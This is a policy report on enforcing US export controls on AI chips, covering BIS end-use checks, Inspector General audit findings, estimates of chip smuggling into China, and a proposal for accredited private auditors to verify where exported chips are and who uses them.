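# Using private auditors and insurers to enforce export controls on high-value goods

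## What does an export control on goods require, and why is it hard to enforce?

An export control bars certain goods from going to certain countries, users or uses without government permission, called a licence. Weapons are the oldest case, but many governments also control "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses, such as radars, machine tools and, in the United States since October 2022, the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American controls on dual-use goods. It writes the rules, grants or refuses licences, and investigates breaches.

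Under the export control on AI chips, American firms may sell the chips in large numbers to much of the world, but they need permission to sell them to China and some other countries. The control's success therefore depends on where a chip is months or years after the sale, when the seller no longer has it. Moving or reselling an exported good to an unauthorized place or user is called diversion.

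### One server, sold to a buyer in Malaysia

A California builder that sells a server with eight Nvidia AI chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia must first work out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. Under the rules of October 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send such a server to China or a further list of countries, or to send it anywhere if the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Malaysia was not on the list, so a Malaysian-owned company could receive the server without a licence, but a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not. BIS rewrites these rules often, so the answer depends on the day the server ships. In January 2026, for example, it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some advanced chips and began deciding case by case, according to *BIS Export Controls*, a review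 by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Even where the rules require a licence, a licence exception may let the export go ahead without an individual licence if it meets stated conditions.

The control still applies after the server arrives in Malaysia. If the Malaysian company ships it on to China, it needs the same permission as for a direct shipment from California. Moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another in this way is called a re-export. A sale to a different user inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which also needs permission in some cases. The American rules also cover chips from factories in Taiwan, because those factories use American technology. Malaysian firms must therefore follow American law as well as their own, and Mondaq's *The Nvidia Chip Scandal* advises them to check their customers against both countries' lists and refuse sales where the final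 destination is unclear.

A seller that ships without a required licence faces a civil penalty regardless of what it knew. If the shipment to Malaysia was lawful and the buyer later diverts the server, the seller is generally liable only if it had knowledge, which the regulations define broadly to include awareness that diversion was highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from the seller's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a buyer whose line of business does not fit the product, a buyer who declines routine installation, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller that sees such a sign must resolve it before shipping. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful.

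In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony to Congress as head of enforcement at BIS, Peters (2026) put the maximum civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He cited a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes equipment for producing chips, and a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte Management for failing to prevent transfers within a country to firms on the Entity List (foreign companies to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without special permission).

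The government's main way to check on goods after delivery is the end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that an exported good is in the right place and with the right user. BIS makes some of these visits before it decides on a licence and others after shipment. The visiting officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer is using the item as the rules and the licence allow, and "unfavorable" means that there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or nobody could find the item.

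### How the duty thins out along the chain

Few AI servers go straight from the chip designer to the final user. Nvidia sells chips to a server builder, which sells finished servers to a distributor or a cloud company. The distributor may sell to a reseller, who sells them again. Each seller is responsible for what it knows or deliberately avoids learning, and it mostly knows about its own customer. Nvidia knows the builder well, while the builder knows the distributor and has a document about the final buyer. The distributor may know the reseller only from a company registration and a bank transfer. The company that knows most about a planned diversion is at the far end of the chain, and is often a foreign shell company that can dissolve before BIS contacts it.

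Firms also have little incentive to find out more than the warning signs oblige them to, because their liability for a lawful sale that ends in diversion depends on what they knew. The rule on wilful avoidance reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a seller three steps away from the diversion can be honestly ignorant.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways smugglers exploit this. They can set up shell companies and buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, or they can set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of the purchase. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) adds that most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed worked with several distributors, used overseas shell companies,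 and relied on simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. CNAS asked chip companies to investigate their customers more thoroughly and to demand that distributors do the same. It also proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

The second route is harder for a seller to detect because the customer does have a data centre. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, discusses Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider with sites in Malaysia. According to press reports, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the remaining 50,000 or so are, or that anyone diverted them. The gap came to light only because Nvidia counted the equipment at the buyer's sites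 after the sale.

BIS has collected penalties from established companies with assets that the American government can reach. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) listed $95 million from the software firm Cadence Design Systems and $36 million in a case involving Bosch, besides the penalty from Applied Materials.

### How much the government can check

BIS made 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year, across all the goods it controls. In those two years it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, and two special agents who flew from the United States to countries that no officer covered. These figures come from the first of two audits discussed below.

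An office in Singapore would be responsible for checking the server in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *ECO* page for that office lists its area as Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand, and lists a single contact, the Regional Export Control Officer. *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the bill's sponsors complained that individual officers often cover several countries and that dozens of countries have no officer at all.

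The United States has asked host governments to help. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). He had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

Investigators inside the United States are also short of time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) put the average enforcement agent's load at 26 cases and 19 leads. For fiscal 2027, Kessler asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and the number of enforcement officials posted overseas from 25 to 65. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the request for the whole agency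 as $450 million and 1,077 positions. On Kessler's figures, each extra enforcement position would cost roughly $480,000 a year, presumably including equipment, travel and systems.

### What the Inspector General found

The Commerce Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published two audits of the checks in 2026. The first, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026), covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. In those years, officers made 676 checks connected with the two countries, mostly on goods at risk of passing through third countries. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors examined all the unfavorable and unverified checks, along with 25 favorable ones selected by judgment, and interviewed the eight specialists who choose what to check.

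The specialists had no common method for choosing shipments. BIS has a document that defines high-risk transactions, but most specialists did not know of it or did not use it. One searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. None made a risk assessment or recorded why they had picked a shipment. They worked through millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

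In 111 of the 157 checks (71 per cent), the case system also lacked shipping records or the evidence that officers had collected on site. When asked, the specialists produced further documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors had still given final ratings. Although the bad results are the ones for which evidence is most needed, the 71 per cent cannot be applied to all 676 checks, because the sample includes every bad result and very few good ones.

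BIS did not always follow up promptly when a check went badly. Seven of the 38 unfavorable ratings led to no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified ones, 15 never reached the internal watch list that triggers closer screening of later licence applications, and 23 got there more than a year late. Specialists added 19 only after the Inspector General's staff asked about them. BIS also keeps a public Unverified List, which makes trade with the named firms harder. It added none of the 29 unverified cases from 2022 and eight of the 65 from 2023. The auditors also planned to examine prosecutions, but only seven of the 290 cases opened had closed, and a case generally takes four to five years.

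BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected a cost study of automated tools as redundant because work on such tools was already under way. It also refused to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to hurry. The Inspector General called that answer nonresponsive and noted that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks.

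BIS also objected to the Inspector General's statement that officers check less than 1 percent of exported items. It replied that the percentage means little because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, carry no security risk. That is a fair point, but neither audit gives the share of controlled shipments that received a visit, which would settle it. BIS also argued that checks work, citing the almost 20 percent of Russia-related checks that ended in a rating other than favorable. Most of those were unverified cases. Officers found signs of a breach in 5.6 percent of the visits and could not complete 13.9 percent.

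The June audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), reviewed all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. Over those years 9.35 million items were exported to the two destinations, or about 14,600 for each check, though the same caveat about soybeans applies.

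Ninety-nine of the 642 checks were still open in the case system. For 23 of them, no officer had made the visit, although the goods were items of concern worth $1.75 million in total. The other 76 were past their deadlines, which are ten days for a favorable result and five for a bad one, and half of those had been open for more than a year. Because the files stayed open, specialists failed to start investigations in five cases and failed to put Chinese firms on the watch list in 13. BIS managers learned of these problems from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether anyone has acted on it.

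BIS agreed to both recommendations, on monitoring and on reporting to the Assistant Secretary. It disputed the main finding that it "has not taken adequate action", arguing that end-use checks are one part of its enforcement. It also blamed the weaknesses on the previous administration. The Inspector General replied that these checks are still the main way BIS verifies that nobody has diverted an exported item.

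Neither audit was specifically about AI servers in Malaysia, but the same office would choose, record and follow up a check on them, using the same case system.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, but CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity many thousands of times to produce a range of results. The inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, came from press reports where possible. As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listed stock implied about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

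Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing capacity was diverted to China through 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100 chip). The first started from a database of cases alleged in indictments and journalism in 2024 and 2025, adjusted down for allegations that may be false and up for undiscovered cases. It gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, then added a share for chips that bypass the open grey market. It gave a median of 700,000. Averaging the two simulations produced a combined median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

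Epoch AI also sets its figures beside those of CNAS and of the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
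| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers and volumes largely from CNAS. The evidence behind them is also concentrated. About 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's database come from two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged scheme by employees of the server builder Super Micro. Neither case has been proved in court.

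The most important assumption is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text (10 to 60 in a footnote). At 10 per cent, the true total would be ten times what reporters and prosecutors have found; at 80 per cent, it would be only a quarter more. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud to set the median, so it is an informed guess.

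Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit.

Nvidia has claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Tom's Hardware quoted the claim in *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, an article about a Chinese company that carried its data to Malaysia and trained a model there on rented servers, which moves no chips and which American rules generally permit. Nvidia's denial is now hard to defend. Peters told Congress of indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over the smuggling of AI chips, and in one case on Epoch AI's list, involving 1,776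 H100s, the plea deal indicates that the chips reached China. The scale of the smuggling is still uncertain, and on that question the doubts about two unproven cases count in Nvidia's favour.

### What pays for it

Controlled chips cost more in China than elsewhere because buyers there cannot get enough of them legally. Epoch AI estimates that the resale price could be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. One seller bought about 2,000 chips for about $50 million and resold them for $103 million, while another resold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent. Selling the chips is not illegal inside China, so the resale carries little legal risk there.

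CNAS put the likely profit from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million and compared it with a BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. That comparison seems too harsh. BIS's budget tables list $86 million for enforcement in fiscal 2024, of which BIS classes $54.7 million as defence-related. The likely profit from the three cases would still be about 1.6 times the full enforcement budget.

The server in Malaysia costs about $250,000 at the average price in Epoch AI's largest case, about $31,000 a chip. Reselling it at 1.5 times that price earns a profit of $125,000, and at twice the price $250,000. The maximum civil penalty is $500,000, twice the value of the sale. A smuggler who cares only about money therefore loses on average if the chance of paying that penalty is above 25 per cent at the lower resale price, or above 50 per cent at the higher one. Prison and the forfeiture of goods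 lower these thresholds, but a shell company may never pay, and BIS does not always impose the maximum.

A government can raise the penalty or the chance of discovery. Peters has asked Congress for higher penalties, and the budget request is an attempt to raise the chance of discovery. If each of 65 overseas officials matched the pace of the 11 officers of 2022 and 2023, about 135 checks a year, BIS would make fewer than 9,000 checks worldwide, or about half of one per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong alone in one year. The number of checks also does not follow the number of shipments. In China and Hong Kong, BIS made 84 checks in fiscal 2020, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024, while exports stayed between 1.6 and 2.1 million items a year. The number of checks depends on how much money Congress appropriates, how many officers BIS has posted and whether the host government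 lets them in. Sales of AI servers do not depend on any of these, and each additional server sold also has to stay where it is. If every buyer had to pay an approved private auditor to inspect what it bought, the money for checking would grow with sales.

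## How would accredited private auditors check exported chips?

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS accredit private, for-profit firms to check exported goods. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one of these firms, which would look for signs of diversion and report them to BIS to investigate. The proposal also covers chipmaking machines. These are large and smugglers rarely move them across borders, so an auditor would mainly check who runs them and what they produce.

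Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out the steps of an inspection that either BIS or an accredited auditor could carry out. They note that the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors yet.

### One order of 500 servers

Suppose the Malaysian data-centre company orders 500 eight-chip servers, or 4,000 chips, for about $125 million. An inspection firm has already applied to BIS for accreditation, and BIS has approved its audit plan, which would need to cover how often the firm visits, how it picks servers to examine and what it does when some are missing. Aarne and Grunewald treat random site visits as the basic standard but would let auditors propose other methods, so a firm that found a cheaper way to notice missing chips could use it and keep the savings.

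The Malaysian company hires the firm, and their contract lets the firm into the data centre. The auditor needs to know what should be there, so Avellar and Grunewald's procedure has the company send several things before a visit. These are its export licence, a statement of how it will use the chips, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will escort the inspector.

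The auditor cannot rely on the company's own list, because a buyer that has resold 100 servers can leave them off it. The exporter's electronic filing for each shipment provides an independent record. BIS can see these filings but the public cannot, so BIS would have to share them with auditors through a secure system. Even then, the filings would show what a company has received over the years, not what it holds today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory.

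At the site, the inspector counts the servers, checks the serial numbers of a few chosen at random against the list, and takes photographs stamped with the time and place. If the inspector finds only 430 of the 500 servers, there may be an innocent explanation, since failed chips are sent back for replacement. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate the Malaysian company would replace about 18 chips a year, but the 70 missing servers would hold 560.

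Aarne and Grunewald would have the auditor report to BIS when it finds evidence of a violation. Avellar and Grunewald would have it report after every visit, listing the serial numbers it checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. The second approach seems better, since BIS could then tell whether the auditor was making the visits in its plan. BIS would also have the evidence on file, which was missing from its own case system for most of the checks that the Inspector General examined.

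The auditor can establish that 70 servers are missing, but it cannot seize records or charge anyone, so BIS would take over. BIS agents would have to find out where the servers went and who knew, and BIS could then fine the company or add it to the Entity List. BIS could also penalize the auditor if it did not carry out its approved plan. An auditor that followed the plan and still missed the smuggling would apparently not be penalized, so it is important that BIS approve only plans that would catch a diversion.

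### Who could do the work

The IAPS proposal names four kinds of candidates: the big accounting firms, inspection and certification companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, the manufacturers themselves, and new specialized firms. Any kind of firm could apply if it met BIS's standards, and the firms would compete for customers.

The accounting firms have offices in most of the countries that buy chips and already count stock for their clients, but they would have to learn to tell a working AI server from an empty case. Inspection companies already do similar work. SGS, for example, verifies the chain of custody of commodities under the European Union's deforestation rules. Manufacturers know the hardware best, and Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites was a rough version of such an audit. However, manufacturers earn money from sales that a strict audit might stop.

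It is unclear whether many firms would apply. IAPS estimates that auditing would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $10,000 a year for the Malaysian company. If that is right, auditing ten million chips would bring the whole industry only $25 million a year. A large accounting firm could lose that business without losing much income, although it would still have its reputation to protect.

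Requiring audits could also create demand for weak ones. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) found that the added demand from audit laws elsewhere comes from smaller firms with little reason to buy an audit voluntarily, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff serve them. It concluded that low-quality audits may limit what a mandate achieves. Many buyers of AI chips are much larger than these firms, but a front company would be a similarly reluctant client, looking for the cheapest certificate that BIS accepts. BIS's accreditation standards would have to be strict enough to make even that certificate reliable.

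### Licence exception or licence condition

BIS could bring in auditors by either of two legal routes. One is a licence exception, which would let some exports that now need a licence go ahead without one if the buyer used an approved auditor. The seller and the buyer would both have a reason to take part, because they would avoid the wait for a licence and the risk of refusal. A buyer that did not want an audit could still apply for a licence.

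This kind of offer has worked before. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal published by rebuilding.tech, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress notes that in 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a set standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise this. Burga would use the same method to reward chip makers for building in security features, such as a way to check a chip's location.

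However, an exception helps only buyers that would otherwise need a licence. Under the October 2023 rules, the Malaysian-owned company could receive its 500 servers without a licence, so an exception would not benefit it, and BIS would have no licence to attach a condition to. The front companies in third countries that CNAS described would be outside the scheme for the same reason. To cover the Malaysian-owned company, BIS would first have to require licences for Malaysia and then exempt the buyers that accept an audit.

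That is a bigger step than the audits themselves, and the government has recently backed away from it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted chip exports to all but 18 countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

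The second route is to make the audit a condition of individual licences. BIS could start with a single sale and ask for more visits where it saw more risk. As the licence holder, the exporter would have to persuade its customer to hire the auditor, and the sale would be the only reward for either of them. BIS already requires licensees sending advanced chips to China to identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent outsiders from using the chips remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute doubts that anyone can check compliance properly inside China, where chips can move after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

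Licence conditions also take more of officials' time. Morrison Foerster expects, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, that more licensed trade will require more resources to monitor and enforce the terms. An audit condition would pass some of that cost to the companies, but BIS would still have to decide each licence, while an exception covers a whole class of buyers at once. According to rebuilding.tech, though, an existing exception for chips works shipment by shipment and has proved cumbersome for both BIS and industry.

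BIS sees less of the trade that passes under license exceptions. An audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, covering fiscal 2015 to 2017, found that BIS had not fully screened shipments that used one existing exception, the Strategic Trade Authorization. If BIS created an exception for audited chips, it would need to confirm that each shipment using it was actually covered by an auditor.

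### The precedent: Validated End-Users

Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could start the programme in two to five months and that six to fourteen could run it. Running it would cost $3 million to $7 million a year, based on the cost per enforcement position in BIS's budget request. They base their confidence partly on the Validated End-User (VEU) programme. Under that programme, BIS vets a foreign buyer once, and exporters may then ship it approved items without a licence for each sale.

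The original programme covers only China and India, and its approved buyers include the Chinese operations of the American firms AMD and Applied Materials. BIS added a version for data centres in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Applicants must normally list their current and potential customers, describe their security, and disclose any dealings with companies on American blacklists. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review each application and consider whether the host government has given assurances about the safe use of the technology.

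An approved data centre reports to BIS every six months on what equipment it holds, when the equipment arrived, how it is using the computing power and who its customers are. It must let American officials inspect the site and the records, and it may not pass the equipment to another company in the same country. Any audit scheme would need a similar ban on resale, or a duty to hire an auditor that passed to each later owner. Otherwise, if the Malaysian importer were a distributor, its duty would be of little use.

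The programme gives BIS practice in vetting companies, reading their reports, arranging visits and withdrawing approval. BIS also issued the data-centre rule without first asking for public comment, as the law allows, so a private auditor scheme could legally start within months. But BIS expected only ten applications for the data-centre version, and the government does the inspecting itself, which is a different job from supervising private inspectors.

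BIS has come closest to using private inspectors in guidelines it added with the AI Diffusion Rule. Under these guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an accredited private assessor must attest each year that a data centre meets federal security standards. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, accredits the assessors. The data centre, not the assessor, counts the chips at each site and reports any it has lost, moved or resold. BIS may audit the records and the buildings. Under Aarne and Grunewald's scheme, a private firm would check the count as well. The guidelines may not last. Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026, although the guidelines were still in the regulations in late August.

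### What the government has to keep

BIS would still decide which goods need an auditor and where those goods may go. It would accredit the firms, approve their plans and withdraw approval from those that fail. It would also have to investigate and punish violations. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods detect violations but that enforcement depends on follow-up by officials.

The government must also remain responsible for intelligence, because an auditor sees only the sites its client declares. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on individual facilities. This contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to judge each country on a wider range of information. For chips, that information would include customs records, informants,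 intercepted messages and business registrations, much of which BIS could not share with a private firm. BIS could still tell an auditor to visit a particular site soon without saying why.

The six to fourteen staff might manage the accreditation and the reports, but someone would also have to investigate each missing server. BIS agents already have heavy caseloads, and some of the unfavorable checks in the Russia audit never became leads. Private auditors could produce many more findings than BIS's own officers do. If the additional findings went into the same case system with no more agents, most might wait there, and smugglers would soon learn that a failed audit has few consequences. The scheme would therefore need some of the extra enforcement staff that BIS has requested.

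### Getting into a data centre abroad

An American official inspecting a building in Malaysia represents a foreign government, and the host can refuse or delay the visit. A private auditor goes in because the building's owner agreed to it in a contract. The VEU programme already relies on such consent, as applicants must agree in writing to allow on-site reviews by American officials.

Consent in advance matters because the United States has little power to compel a foreign company afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone could trace chips through foreign resellers without formal cooperation between governments, because tracing would require access to the resellers' records and perhaps their premises. Friendly governments may not be able to help much either. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, shows that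 American allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or of the rule that extends American controls to foreign-made goods. A contract may be the only way to get access where the host country's law gives its officials no right to inspect.

A host country could forbid its companies to let auditors in. China has a blocking law that can bar companies from complying with foreign measures. One expert quoted by Kharon, a firm that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, thought some Chinese companies would cooperate to please their American or European suppliers, but that getting cooperation would be "tougher" now that the law had become more prominent. Even without a formal ban, officials could put pressure on an auditor's local employees, who live under the country's laws.

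Without an audit, future sales would not qualify for the exemption, and BIS could refuse to license them. Similarly, under Supplement No. 10, a data centre whose status rests on an arrangement between its government and the United States may lose that status if either side cancels the arrangement. BIS could do much less about chips already in the country, and the auditor could report only that it had been unable to complete the visit. The threat of losing future supplies works best on a company that expects to keep buying, and a front company that has already received its chips may not care. The scheme therefore suits a country like Malaysia, whose trade minister has promised to help, better than it suits licensed sales to China.

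### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the general form of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to achieve the outcome at lower cost. The government checks whether each regulator achieves it and withdraws the licences of those that do not. Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public.

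Export auditors would have less freedom than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, because they would not write rules for the data centre and BIS would approve their methods in advance. The scheme otherwise fits the model well, since the outcome is simple (the chips stay where BIS allowed them to go) and there are several ways to check it. rebuilding.tech makes a related argument for security features on chips. Because the conditions are hard to specify in advance, BIS would state the goal, and chip makers would choose the means and prove that they work.

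The government has to be able to check independently whether chips have gone missing. If an auditor reports no missing chips, there is no way to tell from its reports whether its clients are honest or it is not looking hard. Because buyers choose and pay the auditor, competition could reward the least thorough firm unless BIS tests the results itself.

### Compared with a larger BIS

Government inspectors have no client to please, and they can use intelligence that private firms cannot see. They may also cost about the same. IAPS's target of about 70 inspections a month for every million chips comes to 840 a year. Six overseas officers could make that many at the pace of 2022 and 2023. They would cost about $3 million a year, based on the average for a new position, while IAPS estimates $2.5 million for private auditors. The comparison is rough, since a data centre with thousands of servers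 takes longer to inspect than most of the goods that officers check now, and an overseas post probably costs more than the average one.

The better arguments for private auditors are that they would have easier access abroad and a budget that grows with sales. Congress could also tie BIS's budget to sales by charging a fee on each exported chip and letting BIS hire inspectors with the money. But more staff alone would not fix the way BIS works. The Inspector General's audit of fiscal 2015 to 2017 found that BIS could not adequately determine whether its end-use checks met its own selection criteria, and the 2026 audit found a similar weakness. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for better workforce planning in *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025).

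Using private auditors would not remove this problem, because the same agency would supervise them. But the agency may find it easier to supervise a handful of accredited firms against written plans than to search millions of records for a few hundred shipments to check.

### Compared with a heavier duty on exporters

The other alternative would make chip companies responsible for detecting export violations, just as banks are legally responsible for detecting money laundering. Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* argues that banks take this duty seriously because they expect enormous fines if they fail. Large banks often employ thousands of compliance staff, and TD Bank recently paid almost $2 billion for weak money laundering controls. The article calls for much higher penalties for export violations and wants chip companies to audit their customers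 and their customers' customers.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that chip factories used to rely on their customers' own statements about how powerful a chip design was, and that BIS has since required them to look further. A similar duty on large chip designers and server builders would be easier to enforce than one on thousands of foreign buyers, because there are only a few of these companies and they have assets that American courts can reach. It would also not require BIS to accredit anyone.

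A bank holds the customer's money, sees each payment and can freeze the account. A chip company hands over the goods and then sees little unless it visits the site or the chip sends back data. Most of its checks happen before the sale and depend on papers that the customer supplies. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) describes end-use certificates as essentially customers' statements about themselves, which a smuggler will not fill in honestly. Some people inside the exporter may also want the sale to go through. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) describes the allegation that the defendants in the Super Micro case, one of whom was an executive, sent servers through the firm's Taiwan office.

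An exporter that faced a very large fine for any diversion, even one it didn't know about, would have to inspect its customers' sites or pay someone to do it. This would work much like the IAPS design, except that the exporter would choose the auditor. That could be an improvement, because an exporter with billions of dollars at risk would want an auditor that finds missing chips, while a smuggler that has to hire its own auditor would want one that doesn't. Exporters would have that incentive only if Congress or BIS stopped tying a seller's liability to what it knew.

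## What exactly should the auditor be asked to prove?

BIS can judge an auditor's work only if both agree beforehand on what counts as a good result. American officials want the control on AI chips to keep advanced computing power away from China's military and from companies based in China, but no inspector can observe that directly. An auditor would have to check a narrower statement, and there are three candidates:

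- This chip, with this serial number, is at this data centre in Malaysia today.
- The company using this chip is the one BIS approved, and no company based in China owns it.
- Nobody is using this chip's computing power for a forbidden purpose.

Avellar and Grunewald also sort their ten verification methods by whether they check location, user or use, and rate how reliably each would detect a violation. Three of the six location methods earn a "high" rating, but none of the four methods for users and uses does. The ratings reflect the researchers' judgment rather than test results.

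### Where the chip is

Location is the easiest claim to prove because the auditor can inspect the chip in person. The auditor should match the chip's serial number to the export filing and preferably see the chip running, since a label is easier to copy than the cryptographic key inside a working chip. The owner is the most likely party to dispute a bad result. It may say that the chip is away for repair or that the exporter recorded the wrong number, and it can usually settle the dispute by producing the chip or the repair firm's receipt.

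A dummy server with a copied label would cause a false pass, as would a real server that leaves the day after the visit. A carelessly worded audit goal could too. If the goal names only the country, a server still passes after moving across Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese-owned firm, although that transfer needs a licence. The goal should therefore name the site.

False alarms come mostly from repairs, bad records and imprecise instruments. Early systems that estimate a chip's position from signals are accurate to within a few hundred miles, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Hanoi is only about a hundred miles from the Chinese border, so they could not distinguish a lawful chip there from a smuggled one in southern China.

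### Who the user is

No single item proves who controls a company. An auditor would collect the registration number, the shareholders and their percentages, the directors' names and the site addresses, and check them against the American blacklists. Suppose the Malaysian company belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a trust in a country that keeps ownership records secret. The auditor can report that it traced ownership as far as the trust, but not who is behind the trust.

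A false pass here is a front company whose listed owners hold the shares for someone else. Avellar and Grunewald warn that commercial screening services are no more accurate than the records they hold. A false alarm might be a Singaporean start-up with one Chinese minority investor. A company can dispute a fail by producing more documents, and BIS can dispute a pass using intelligence that it may not be able to show anyone.

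The legal test can also change. In November 2025, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. An auditor could have failed a buyer under that rule in October and passed the same buyer in December, even if its ownership had not changed.

### What the computing power is for

The statement about use is a claim that something never happens, which makes it the hardest to prove. An auditor can ask whether a customer's declared purpose fits its business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "low", because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would plausibly need many chips. If the data centre rents out its chips, its logs and bills also show how much work each customer did:

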